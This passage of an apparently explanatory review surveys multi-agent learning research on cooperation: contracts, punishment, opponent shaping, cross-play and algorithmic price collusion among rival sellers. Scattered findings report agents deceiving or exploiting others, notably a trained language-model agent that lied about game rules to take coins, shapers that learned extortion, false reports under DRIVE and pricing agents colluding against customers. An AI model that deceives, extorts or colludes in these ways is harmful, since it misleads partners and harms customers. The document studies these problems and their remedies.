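In the prisoner's dilemma, groups of two, four and eight agents that could make contracts earned the highest possible total reward, far more than selfish agents or agents that could only give gifts. Standard training with contracts did worse in the larger versions of Cleanup and Harvest, probably because agents had to choose contracts before they had learned how to play under them. The researchers therefore first trained the agents to play under random contracts, then kept that behavior fixed while training them to propose and accept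 contracts. Total rewards in Cleanup, Harvest and a traffic game then matched or exceeded those of a single controller that chose every agent's actions, except in Harvest with two agents, where food was plentiful enough for selfish agents to do best.

### Enforcing promises

Contracts can also require agents to take particular actions. Willis and colleagues note that these contracts can be burdensome to write because an agent may have to decide what it would agree to for every combination of actions in every state. Christoffersen and colleagues write that no selfish agent would promise to clean the river in Cleanup without receiving reward in return.

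Promised actions can work when both sides benefit directly. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Anthony and colleagues, 2020) uses a game in which three players each start with five chips. On each turn, a player gives one of its chips to another player or throws it away. Whoever has the most chips at the end wins 1 point, which is shared if players tie. Ordinary learners threw all their chips away and earned a third of a point each. Two players who exchange chips can earn half a point each and leave the third with nothing, but each risks giving a chip and getting none back.

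When two of the agents could make agreements that the environment enforced by restricting their moves, they learned to exchange chips and shut out the third. In a less intrusive version, an agent had six turns to keep its promise and lost 1 point if it failed. Agents could avoid this penalty by never signing an agreement, so the researchers sometimes forced them to sign during training. The agents then learned to form alliances but exchanged fewer chips than under the strict agreements, probably because they did not always keep their promises.

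### When the reward scale changes

A payment that is large enough to support cooperation at the start of training may become too small if the game's rewards grow. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) name worn sensors and shifting demand as possible causes of such changes. They compared several methods, including MATE, in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. In their prisoner's dilemma, a token worth 1 point is just enough to support cooperation. If all the game's rewards grow tenfold, the token would have to be worth 10 points.

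Their own method, DRIVE, bases payments on differences between the agents' rewards:

1. An agent that does at least as well as it expected reports its latest reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own recent average and sends back the difference.
3. The first agent adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward. Each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it has calculated from its own.

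Suppose a player in the prisoner's dilemma keeps cooperating with a defector, so that its average reward is 0. The defector reports its reward of 5, and the cooperator sends back the difference, 0 − 5 = −5. This lowers the defector's training reward to 0 and raises the cooperator's to 5. Cooperating now earns more than defecting against both a cooperator (3 versus 0) and a defector (5 versus 1). If every payoff is multiplied by ten, the difference is too.

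Altmann and colleagues prove that these incentives persist under any scaling or shift that affects all agents equally. The proof doesn't cover a fault in only one agent's sensor, and it doesn't guarantee that the agents will learn to cooperate.

The researchers ran each method 20 times in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Coin Game with two and four agents, and Harvest with twelve. With constant rewards, MATE and DRIVE both did well, with MATE slightly ahead in Harvest. They then varied the rewards over 4,000 rounds of training. DRIVE's results barely changed in separate tests where rewards grew steadily to five times their original size, shrank to about 2% of it, or rose in steps from ten times their original size. When rewards rose and fell in waves, cooperation dropped briefly as the rewards approached zero and then recovered.

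MATE failed to maintain cooperation in every test except Harvest with steady growth, and sometimes did worse than selfish learning. Yang and colleagues' method coped with the changes in the four-player Coin Game but not in the other games.

### Who pays for punishment

Fines can deter defection, but an agent that imposes them often loses reward too, so each agent would prefer the others to do the punishing. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) notes that both the punisher and the punished lose from such punishment, and nobody receives what they lose. A reward from one agent to another increases their combined payoff if the recipient gains more than the giver loses.

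In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026), agents punish each other according to a rule. Each agent first trains a network to identify the co-player actions that would reduce its own reward most. It then fines those actions, with larger fines for more harmful ones. At first it punishes every defection it detects, but it punishes a co-player less often if fines fail to reduce that player's defections.

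In one test, five agents played the common-fund game described earlier, but with contributions tripled instead of doubled, so contributing lowered an agent's own score by 0.4 points. If each of the four other agents fines a non-contributor δ points, contributing is better when 4δ exceeds 0.4, or when δ exceeds 0.1. In practice, all the agents contributed once δ reached 0.3, even when an agent lost 1.4 points for each fine it imposed. At δ = 0.2, they all contributed only if that loss was 0.4 points or less.

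The calculation assumes that all four agents keep punishing. At δ = 0.3, an agent could stop and keep the reward it gives up to punish, because the other three agents' fines would still add up to 0.9. Agents that learned for themselves whether to punish might therefore leave punishing to one another, and the fines could disappear.

Tang and colleagues also tested the method in four longer games. In the snow-clearing game, an agent pays 4 points to clear a pile and everyone gains 6. In the foraging game, some agents can pick forbidden berries, which permanently lowers the value of the other berries. The researchers compared the full method with a version that punished every detected defection and one whose detection network had not been trained. The group's total rewards were:

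| Game | Full method | Always punish | Untrained detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 24.6 | 24.6 | 0.0 |
| Snow clearing | 119.6 | 119.5 | 31.8 |
| Stag hunt | 19.0 | 19.0 | 0.0 |
| Foraging | 439.3 | 438.8 | 60.6 |

Accurate detection was essential, but adjusting how often agents punished made almost no difference when the agents were copies of each other, because they soon stopped defecting and rarely needed to punish. The adjustment was more useful against scripted players that always defected, because it avoided repeated fines that achieved nothing.

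The totals exclude both the fines and the points agents lose by imposing them. In the Coin Game, the fine and the punisher's loss could each be as high as 1.1 points, so a single punishment could take 2.2 points from the pair. The results also come from only five runs per game.

### Bribery, extortion and false reports

An agent that can pay others will learn to pay for any behavior that benefits itself, whether or not the group benefits. When Yang and colleagues paired one of their agents with an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma, their agent defected and paid its partner to cooperate. Suppose each agent earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and its partner earns 0. The defector then has to offer only a little over 1 to make cooperating better for its partner than defecting. It keeps nearly 4, which is more than it would get from mutual cooperation,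 but the two agents' total falls from 6 to 5. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that preventing such exploitation is an open problem.

Rewards that agents give each other can also encourage threats. In Tang and colleagues' Coin Game, a player who takes another player's coin gains 1 point, and the owner loses 2. The owner would benefit from giving the other player 1.5 points to leave the coin alone. But that player would then earn more by threatening to take coins than by ignoring them. Requiring the player to give the owner 1.5 points for each coin taken would also deter taking coins, without rewarding threats.

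In Christoffersen and colleagues' traffic game, an ambulance loses 100 points for each moment of delay and the cars ahead lose 1. The ambulance can give the cars points to let it through. This raises the total reward, but a designer may reasonably want the cars to give way without receiving points.

Methods that rely on agents' reports give agents an incentive to lie. Suppose two DRIVE agents both cooperate and earn 3. If one falsely reports a difference of −10, the other's training reward falls to −7. If the liar also uses the false figure to calculate its own reward, that reward rises to 13. Altmann and colleagues recognise false reports as a weakness and suggest random audits as a possible remedy. Using the lowest reported difference makes the problem worse, because one false report can override any number of honest ones.

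### Central planners

A central planner can impose taxes and transfers that agents cannot refuse, and no agent has to give up reward to punish another. The planner still has to know who did what, and the tax needed to deter defection depends on who receives the revenue. If the planner taxes defection in the prisoner's dilemma and splits the revenue equally between both players, a lone defector gets half its tax back. Deterring it then requires 5 − t/2 < 3, or t above 4, which is twice the payment needed when all the money goes to the victim. In a large group the defector's refund is much smaller, so the difference matters less.

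Yang and colleagues cite 2018 work in which Tobias Baumann and colleagues trained a central planner to reward players in simple two-player games so as to raise their total reward. Christoffersen and colleagues tested a more centralised design, in which a single controller chose every agent's actions. It did better than their two-stage contract training in a public goods game, especially with more agents, but usually did no better in Cleanup or Harvest. One likely reason is that the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Eight agents with eight actions each have almost 17 million combinations. A planner that only sets taxes avoids this problem because each agent still chooses its own actions, so the controller's results are weak evidence about how well such a planner would do.

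A planner's objective can leave out third parties, as the λ formula does. For example, a planner that maximised the joint profit of two rival sellers would tax price cuts.

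## Training with varied and adapting partners

Agents can also learn to cooperate when each keeps its selfish reward and none transfers reward to another. A co-player that is still learning changes its policy according to what has earned it reward, so an agent can gain by making cooperation the co-player's most rewarding choice. Researchers call this opponent shaping, although the "opponent" can be any co-player.

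### The extra term in LOLA

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced the first such method, LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. An ordinary selfish agent, or naive learner, updates its policy as if the co-player's policy were fixed. A LOLA agent instead maximises the return it would get after the co-player's next update.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine the two players' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. Player 1's update follows from three steps:

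1. A naive player 2 changes θ₂ in the direction that raises its own return, so Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂, where η is the size of the step.
2. After that change, player 1's return is approximately V₁ + Δθ₂ × ∂V₁/∂θ₂.
3. Player 1 adjusts θ₁ to raise this new return. Its policy affects Δθ₂, because the way it plays determines which changes pay off for player 2.

The resulting update is proportional to

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂

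The first part is the naive learner's gradient. The rest multiplies how much player 1 would gain from a change in player 2's policy by how much player 1 can influence that change.

In the single-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the extra term pushes player 1 further towards defection. If player 1 cooperates with probability p, player 2 gains 1 + p by defecting instead of cooperating, so player 2's incentive to defect grows as player 1 cooperates more often.

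Repetition lets player 1 respond to what player 2 did. Suppose player 1 cooperates with probability a after player 2 has cooperated and with probability b after player 2 has defected, while player 2 cooperates with probability q in every round. If a, b and q all start at 0.5, the gradients of player 1's average reward in a long game are:

| | Naive gradient | Extra LOLA term |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating after cooperation (a) | −0.75 | +10.5η |
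| Cooperating after defection (b) | −0.75 | −14η |

A naive learner lowers both probabilities and moves towards constant defection. When η is above about 0.07, a LOLA agent raises a and lowers b, moving towards tit-for-tat.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where each player gets −1 per round for joint cooperation and −2 for joint defection. Over 50 runs with exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81% of the time and averaged −1.06, while pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, both did better than agents in naive pairs, but the LOLA agent gained more, averaging −1.28 to the naive learner's −1.54.

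### Limits of LOLA

LOLA needs the co-player's policy parameters, rewards and learning rule, which a rival would rarely share. Foerster and colleagues also tried estimating the co-player's network from its moves. In the Coin Game, agents with full access picked up coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for agents that estimated the co-player's network.

The amount of computation required is another obstacle. According to *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025), it grows with the square of the number of parameters. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, that square is 49 quintillion.

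LOLA is also inconsistent when two LOLA agents train together, because each treats the other as a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. This can move the agents away from a stable outcome they had already reached. COLA trains a neural network to find update rules that are consistent with each other. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) restores a term that LOLA had dropped and combines LOLA with a more stable rule. Both methods still need the co-player's parameters. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) reduces the information to track by modelling how the co-player's beliefs change instead of modelling its whole network.

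### Shaping over many updates

Meta-learned shaping treats a series of games as one long episode and does not calculate the co-player's updates. The co-player learns between games. The shaper maximises its total reward over the series, so it can learn by trial and error that giving up some reward in an early game gains it more in later ones. In M-FOS, which Christopher Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, one network chooses the policy for another to play. Shaper, from 2024, uses a single recurrent network that retains information from earlier games.

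In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) found a flaw in how M-FOS assigns credit. A naive learner usually updates its policy from a batch of games played in parallel. With 100 games in the batch, an action in one game has only about a hundredth of the influence on the update, but the update then affects all 100 of the next games. M-FOS gives too much weight to the current game and so loses most of the signal about shaping. Their method, COALA-PG, corrects this weighting and needs no access to the co-player's policy or learning rule.

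Against naive learners, agents trained this way learned extortion. An extortionate policy makes cooperation the co-player's best choice but keeps most of the gain. William Press and Freeman Dyson described such policies in 2012. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one of them cooperates with these probabilities:

| Previous round | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
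| Only the extortioner defected | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

A co-player that always cooperates with this extortioner earns 1.91 per round, while the extortioner earns 3.73. The co-player has no reason to change, because if it always defected, both would eventually earn only 1 per round.

When two extortioners meet, each can earn more by cooperating more often, because the other's policy rewards cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues found that further training therefore led extortioners to cooperate. Training naive and learning-aware agents together from the start also produced cooperation. The naive learners gave the learning-aware agents a reason to switch from defection to extortion, and encounters between learning-aware agents then turned extortion into cooperation. Groups without naive learners stayed in mutual defection because their members could not observe how a co-player learns.

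This may also explain why LOLA works. A LOLA agent models its co-player as a naive learner that starts from the co-player's real policy. After a few simulated updates, this learner still resembles the real co-player, so the agent trains against something like another extortioner. When Meulemans and colleagues increased the number of simulated updates, the learner resembled the co-player less, and the agents tried to extort each other and earned little.

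In a two-player version of Cleanup, agents trained with COALA-PG got naive partners to do more of the cleaning and to freeze the agents less often. The naive partners still earned more than with agents trained by earlier shaping methods. When two learning-aware agents played each other, they shared the cleaning more evenly.

In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to serve as the learning rule. After each match, the network uses the agent's own experience to update the agent's policy. The researchers trained the rule with 40% of the weight on self-play, 40% on naive learners and 20% on players that almost always cooperated or defected, then added opponents trained to exploit it. The rule ranked first on average in a tournament covering five games, and also ranked first in self-play.

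The self-play result is weaker evidence for cooperation between selfish agents than it looks, because shared reward helped to produce the rule. When Lee and colleagues trained the rule against itself, they credited each agent with the average of both agents' returns, which amounts to a team spirit of 1. The agents' own rewards stay selfish once the rule is in use.

### Adapting to a partner within a game

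In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) obtained cooperation without separate naive and learning-aware agents. Their agents use recurrent networks that take in every earlier move of the current game. An agent can work out how its partner plays and adapt to it without changing its network weights, which is called in-context learning.

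Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a simple fixed player. A fixed player had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round, all drawn at random between 0 and 1. Games lasted 100 rounds, and the agents had to infer from the moves what kind of partner they had.

The researchers tried two learning algorithms. One, A2C, is a standard policy-gradient method. The other, predictive policy improvement (PPI), trains a network to predict the game, simulates 15 rounds ahead and favours the actions that lead to more reward. With ten runs each, the outcomes between learning agents were the same for both algorithms:

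| Training | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Mixed population, partners unidentified | Cooperation |
| Mixed population, partners identified at the start | Mutual defection |
| Only another learning agent as partner | Mutual defection |

An agent that knows it faces another learner can defect without testing how its partner responds, and an agent that never meets varied partners has no reason to learn to adapt. For PPI, however, though not for A2C, the last comparison changed two things at once, because the researchers also replaced the games between fixed players in PPI's initial training data with random moves.

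Weis and colleagues then reproduced the process in stages. They trained an agent against fixed players only, and it learned to find a good response within a game. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort the frozen one. An agent that adapts to its partner's behaviour can be steered by that partner, much as a naive learner can. When two of the extorting agents trained against each other, both became more cooperative.

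With A2C, the last stage was unreliable. Pairs of extortioners moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back into mutual defection. All of these experiments use small networks in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so it is uncertain whether varied partners are enough in games where cooperation takes a long sequence of actions.

Differences in learning speed may also help. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), simulated populations of selfish gradient learners reached lasting cooperation when their members learned at different speeds. Populations with equal learning speeds also did so when small random changes disturbed the learning. These agents had no model of how their partners learn.

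### Advantage Alignment and language models

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) made shaping cheap enough for large networks. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average choice in that situation. Ordinary policy-gradient training makes actions with positive advantages more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's own advantage A₁ at time t with

A₁ + βγ × S₁ × A₂

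Here A₂ is the co-player's advantage, S₁ is the discounted sum of the agent's own earlier advantages, and β sets the strength of the shaping. Suppose cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for its co-player, and βγ is 0.5. If recent play has gone well for the agent and S₁ is 2, the adjusted advantage is −1 + 3 = 2, so cooperation becomes more likely. If S₁ is −2, it falls to −4 and cooperation becomes less likely. The agent learns to return both good and bad treatment. In larger groups, the extra term is a sum over all co-players (*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, 2026).

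Piche and colleagues applied the method to language models. They first confirmed that ordinary selfish training made Qwen, Llama and Gemma models greedy in three games, even when the models had started out fairly cooperative. One game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and in the other two, players propose how to divide items. In the simpler division game, both players know what each item is worth to the other. In Trust-and-Split, each player holds a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages before proposing a split, and their combined payoff is highest if they tell the truth and give the coins to whoever values them more.

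The researchers then trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with Advantage Alignment, using eight runs per game. The table gives average rewards per round, with the first-named player's reward first:

| Pairing | Known values | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Greedy player with itself | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy player | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
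| Cooperator and greedy player | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |

The trained agents resisted greedy players far better than unconditional cooperators did. They also took advantage of the cooperators, though less than the greedy players did.

In a further test, the researchers trained a new selfish agent against a fixed one. When the fixed agent was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to a low level of reasoning, the new agent learned to lie about the rules. For example, it claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and asked for fewer coins. When the fixed agent was an Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent could not profit by cheating and learned to cooperate.

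Training against stored past versions was not enough to make the agents cooperate. Without the shaping term, they became greedy in all three games. When the shaping term was kept, past versions helped the agents cooperate in the game with known values, where removing those versions lowered average reward from 111.4 to 82.7.

Two of the eight runs with Advantage Alignment still ended in greedy play. When Piche and colleagues used the same settings for another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. Training also requires the co-player's advantages, so the developer has to control both agents or get the other developer's help. Once trained, the agent needs only what it can observe in the game.

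### When shaping only exploits

Cooperation depends on the partner being able to push back. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained one copy of the small language model Gemma 2 2B as a shaper and another as a naive learner. The shaper saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after the naive learner had updated several times. The table gives average rewards per round over five runs, or ten for the pairs of naive learners in chicken and the stag hunt:

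| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The first row strongly supports the objection that shaping can be used to exploit a partner. The partner earned far less than the 1 it could have secured by always defecting. During training, the shaper cut its cooperation sharply, held it at a level that kept the partner cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further. By then, the partner probably tried defection too rarely to learn that defecting earned more. The partner did no better when it started out defecting three quarters of the time.

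In the stag hunt, neither player gains by exploiting a partner that hunts stag, so the same method led both players to the better equilibrium. The researchers also achieved cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but only by changing the shaper's reward so that joint cooperation became its best outcome. With a purely selfish reward, whether shaping helps both players depends on the game and on how well the partner can resist exploitation.

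### Partners from separate training runs

Agents that cooperate reliably with their training partners may still fail with unfamiliar partners in cross-play. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which every pair of separately trained agents plays together without further learning.

Agents can fail to coordinate with unfamiliar partners even when they share the same goal. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports on a cooking game in which players share one score. In one kitchen layout, ten separately trained agents did well with their own copies, but most of the mixed pairs performed poorly or failed completely. Training from more varied starting positions removed the complete failures. In two other layouts, agents trained by ordinary self-play already worked well with unfamiliar partners, so the difficulty depends on how many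 incompatible ways there are to do the task.

In their language-model experiments, Piche and colleagues paired trained agents only with agents from the run with the same number, so two Advantage Alignment agents from different runs never played each other. If two of eight runs produce greedy agents, only 15 of the 28 possible pairings between different runs match two cooperative agents, and even those agents could have learned different ways of communicating.

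### Different ideas of a fair split

Cross-play is harder still when partners disagree about which cooperative outcome is best. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied this with a repeated game in which two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert:

| | Co-player chooses Bach | Co-player chooses Stravinsky |
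|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Coordinating on Bach gives the higher total payoff, coordinating on Stravinsky gives more equal payoffs, and alternating between them is a compromise. A reasonable principle supports each outcome, but players who insist on different ones will clash. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't raise this problem, because reasonable principles all favour joint cooperation, and LOLA agents from separate training runs did cooperate in that game.

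In the concert game, LOLA agents often failed to cooperate with partners from other training runs. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier draft of this work by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, reports average rewards over 40 runs. Agents that had trained together earned 2.69 and 1.34, while agents from different runs earned about half as much, 1.30 and 0.70. Each run had settled on its own cooperative outcome, and the agents' tit-for-tat policies then probably punished partners from other runs for not following it.

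The researchers also tested agents with an explicit definition of fairness. Each had a cooperative policy that maximised a chosen measure of the group's welfare, and a policy for punishing partners that defected. Separately trained agents that both maximised total reward earned 3.87 and 0.97. When both used a measure that gave equality a high weight, they earned 2 each. When one maximised total reward and the other used the equality-weighted measure, both earned nothing.

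In a version of the Coin Game where the most productive outcome favoured one player, Stastny and colleagues found that the effect of disagreement depended on which player held which principle. Cooperation scored 0.12, where 1 is the best possible, when player 1 maximised total reward and player 2 favoured equality, but 0.92 when they swapped principles. In the second case, each player was probably following the principle that favoured the other, so neither had anything to punish.

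One remedy is to let agents accept more than one principle of fairness. Stastny and colleagues built agents that check whether a partner is following a different principle. If so, they choose again from the principles they accept, and they punish only behaviour that none of those principles allows. In the Coin Game version, replacing player 2 with one of these flexible agents raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69, and making both players flexible raised it to 0.91.

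A stubborn partner can exploit a flexible agent. If one agent accepts either principle and its partner accepts only one, both will end up following the partner's principle. Each developer therefore has a reason to build a stubborn agent and hope that the others build flexible ones. If they all build stubborn agents, the agents fail to agree. The developers could avoid this by settling on a common principle before training, though that becomes harder as the systems and their tasks grow more complex.

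### Tests with unfamiliar co-players

Cross-play usually covers only partners trained by the same method. Melting Pot also tests agents with partners that its designers prepared separately. Agents first train on a game with one another. In the test, a focal population drawn from these agents plays the same game with a background population of bots that were absent from training. The agents have already trained with the same rules and map, so a drop in performance reflects difficulty with the new co-players. The first version had about 85 such tests, and *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* proposes turning newer agents into bots to keep the tests difficult.

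The score is the focal population's own performance, so it does not measure cooperation directly. Agents that exploit generous bots can score well, as the shaper in the prisoner's dilemma did. A designer who wants cooperation also has to check the bots' rewards.

Recent tests apply the same idea to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) tests how well language-model agents generalise when interests partly conflict. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) also changes the map and hides some of the rules, so an agent must work out how the game works while adjusting to the other players. These conditions are closer to those outside the laboratory, but they make failures harder to interpret. An agent that never cleans the river may be free-riding, or it may not have discovered that cleaning makes the apples grow.

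## Collusion between rival sellers and rewards that prevent it

Most of the methods described so far help agents cooperate. When the agents are rival sellers, cooperation harms customers by raising prices. Economists can calculate what sellers would earn under competition and under a perfect cartel, so they can measure how much a pair of agents has colluded.

### A price game with two sellers

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, placed two Q-learning agents in a simulated market. In each period, both choose one of 15 prices at the same time. Each unit costs 1 to supply, and seller i sells

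q_i = e^((2 − p_i)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. The 1 at the end represents customers who buy nothing. A seller that cuts its price wins some customers from its rival and some who would not otherwise have bought. Its reward is its profit, (p_i − 1)q_i.

The formula gives the following results. Customers' gain is the value they get from the products beyond what they pay, by the standard measure for this type of demand:

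| Prices | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.715 |
| Both charge 1.78 | 0.323 | 0.323 | 0.440 |
| Seller 1 cuts to 1.60, seller 2 charges 1.78 | 0.355 | 0.225 | 0.531 |
| Both charge 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 | 0.327 |

The competitive price, 1.473, is the Nash equilibrium of a single period. The monopoly price, 1.925, maximizes the sellers' joint profit. When both charge 1.78, each can gain 0.032 in the next period by undercutting the other, so the sellers face a kind of prisoner's dilemma.

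The collusion index places the sellers' average profit between these two benchmarks:

index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

It is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. Two sellers who both charge 1.78 score 0.87.

Each agent saw only the two prices from the previous period, which gives 225 possible situations. The agents used a discount factor of 0.95. They chose prices at random at first and explored less over time. Calvano and colleagues treated learning as complete when neither agent's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 periods.

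The index ended between 0.7 and 0.9 across a wide range of learning and exploration settings. In the setting the researchers studied most closely, it was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. The agents could not communicate, and each earned reward only for its own profit. Each had its own Q-table, unlike the learners in the proof about the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

### One forced price cut

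High prices alone do not prove collusion as economists define it, because the sellers may not have learned that undercutting pays. In collusion, each seller keeps its price high because a cut would provoke retaliation. To test for this, Calvano and colleagues took pairs of trained agents and forced one agent to cut its price for one period, to the level that maximised its immediate profit. Both agents then followed their learned policies again.

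When one agent was forced to cut its price, the rival cut its price too, and both prices then rose back to their old level, usually within five to seven periods. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped to about 1.54, however large the forced cut was. The forced cut reduced the first agent's total discounted profit in more than 95% of cases, typically by 3–4%.

Calvano and colleagues had other reasons to interpret this as punishment. After a small forced price cut, both agents cut their prices further before raising them, which would be odd if prices were simply drifting back to a resting point. Agents also priced almost competitively when they could not rely on threats. Without memory of past prices, they scored only slightly higher on the index than the coarse price grid would produce by itself. With a discount factor of 0.35, which makes future losses matter little, the index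 was 0.16.

### Threats or untested price cuts

The alternative explanation is that agents can get stuck at a price because a Q-learner updates its estimate only for the price it has just charged. Suppose two agents have settled at 1.78 and almost stopped exploring. Each agent's estimate of its earnings at 1.60 dates from when its rival priced differently, and it may be too low. If so, the agent never tries 1.60 and so never corrects the estimate.

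*Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes evidence for this from 2022. Agents that learned only from the prices they had charged could sustain prices close to the monopoly level. Agents that also calculated what other prices would have earned them priced competitively. When charging 1.78, such an agent would calculate in every period that 1.60 would have earned 0.355 instead of 0.323, but this calculation leaves out any later retaliation. The evidence shows that high prices can arise without threats, not that Calvano and colleagues' agents used none.

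Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, examined the learned policies themselves. They trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the same game and reproduced the price war and recovery. They then switched learning off and ran further tests:

- They forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs the rival cut its price, much as it did after a price cut. Epivent and Lambin had already found this response in the same game.
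- They followed prices from all 225 situations. In 914 pairs, every starting point led back to the same price or cycle of prices, so prices would recover from any disturbance.
- They paired each agent with a scripted rival that kept its price high until someone undercut it, then charged the competitive price for ever. Within four periods, 77% of the agents had undercut it.

The first two results don't rule out punishment. A punishing policy can respond to any departure from the agreed price, including an increase. Pavlov, which can be an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, also leads back to cooperation from every situation.

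A stronger argument is that the agents could have earned more. For each agent, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the most profitable policy against its partner's fixed policy. As in the original study, a single price cut usually lost money (in 92% of pairs). But the best policy, which could combine many price changes, earned 17.5% more on average than the one the agent had learned. In five pairs trained until the agents' behaviour was stable, as Calvano and colleagues had done, the gain was still 10.4%.

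This seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who found that about half their pairs were in equilibrium and that agents gave up only 0.2% of their profit on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the two studies measured different things. As they understand it, Calvano and colleagues' calculation covered one change at a time, in situations the pair actually reached. A longer plan can lead the rival into situations where it responds badly.

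The learned price wars therefore deter a single price cut, but they would not deter a seller that planned several moves ahead. Threat-based collusion is still possible for learning agents. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that in some runs, more advanced algorithms learned collusive policies that were best responses to each other, and that these algorithms learned much faster than Q-learning.

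### Meeting a new rival

An agent that had learned a general strategy for collusion should be able to use it with an unfamiliar rival. Calvano and colleagues tested this by pairing agents from different sessions and letting them continue to learn without exploring. The index fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso kept their agents' learning switched off, so the agents could not adapt to the new rival. Their index, calculated from prices instead of profits, fell from 0.669 to 0.134. If both sellers charge the same price, these figures correspond to profit indices of about 0.87 and 0.22, which agree closely with the other study's results.

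The agents had thus learned to collude with a particular partner, much as separately trained agents in the concert game each learned their own way of cooperating. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes research in which collusion broke down when policies moved from their training environment to the market. Replacing a rival could therefore lower prices for a while, but sellers whose agents keep learning may collude again.

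Slow learning is also a practical obstacle. In one typical setting, the agents took about 850,000 periods to settle, or almost a century at one price change an hour. A seller could train its agent in simulation first, but the agent would then face a different rival in the real market.

Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that margins at German petrol stations rose in two-station markets where both stations had adopted pricing software. It is hard to tell from such data whether the software used threats, had stopped testing price cuts or raised prices for some other reason. Customers pay more in each case, but the best remedy may depend on the cause.

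### How CURB penalises retaliation

Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, introduced CURB (Collusion Unwinding via Reward shaping and Belief injection), a training method designed to remove the threats of retaliation. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024) had earlier proposed a method that also added a penalty to Q-learning, but the right size of penalty depended on the market.

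CURB changes each agent's reward to

training reward = profit − κ × D

where κ is the penalty strength and D measures how differently the agent behaves after a rival's defection. The program calculates D as follows:

1. It looks back over the last 500 periods and counts a rival's price as a defection if it was below the median.
2. It records how often the agent chose each price in the period after a defection, and how often it did so after other prices.
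3. It adds up the differences between the two sets of frequencies, ignoring their signs, and halves the total.

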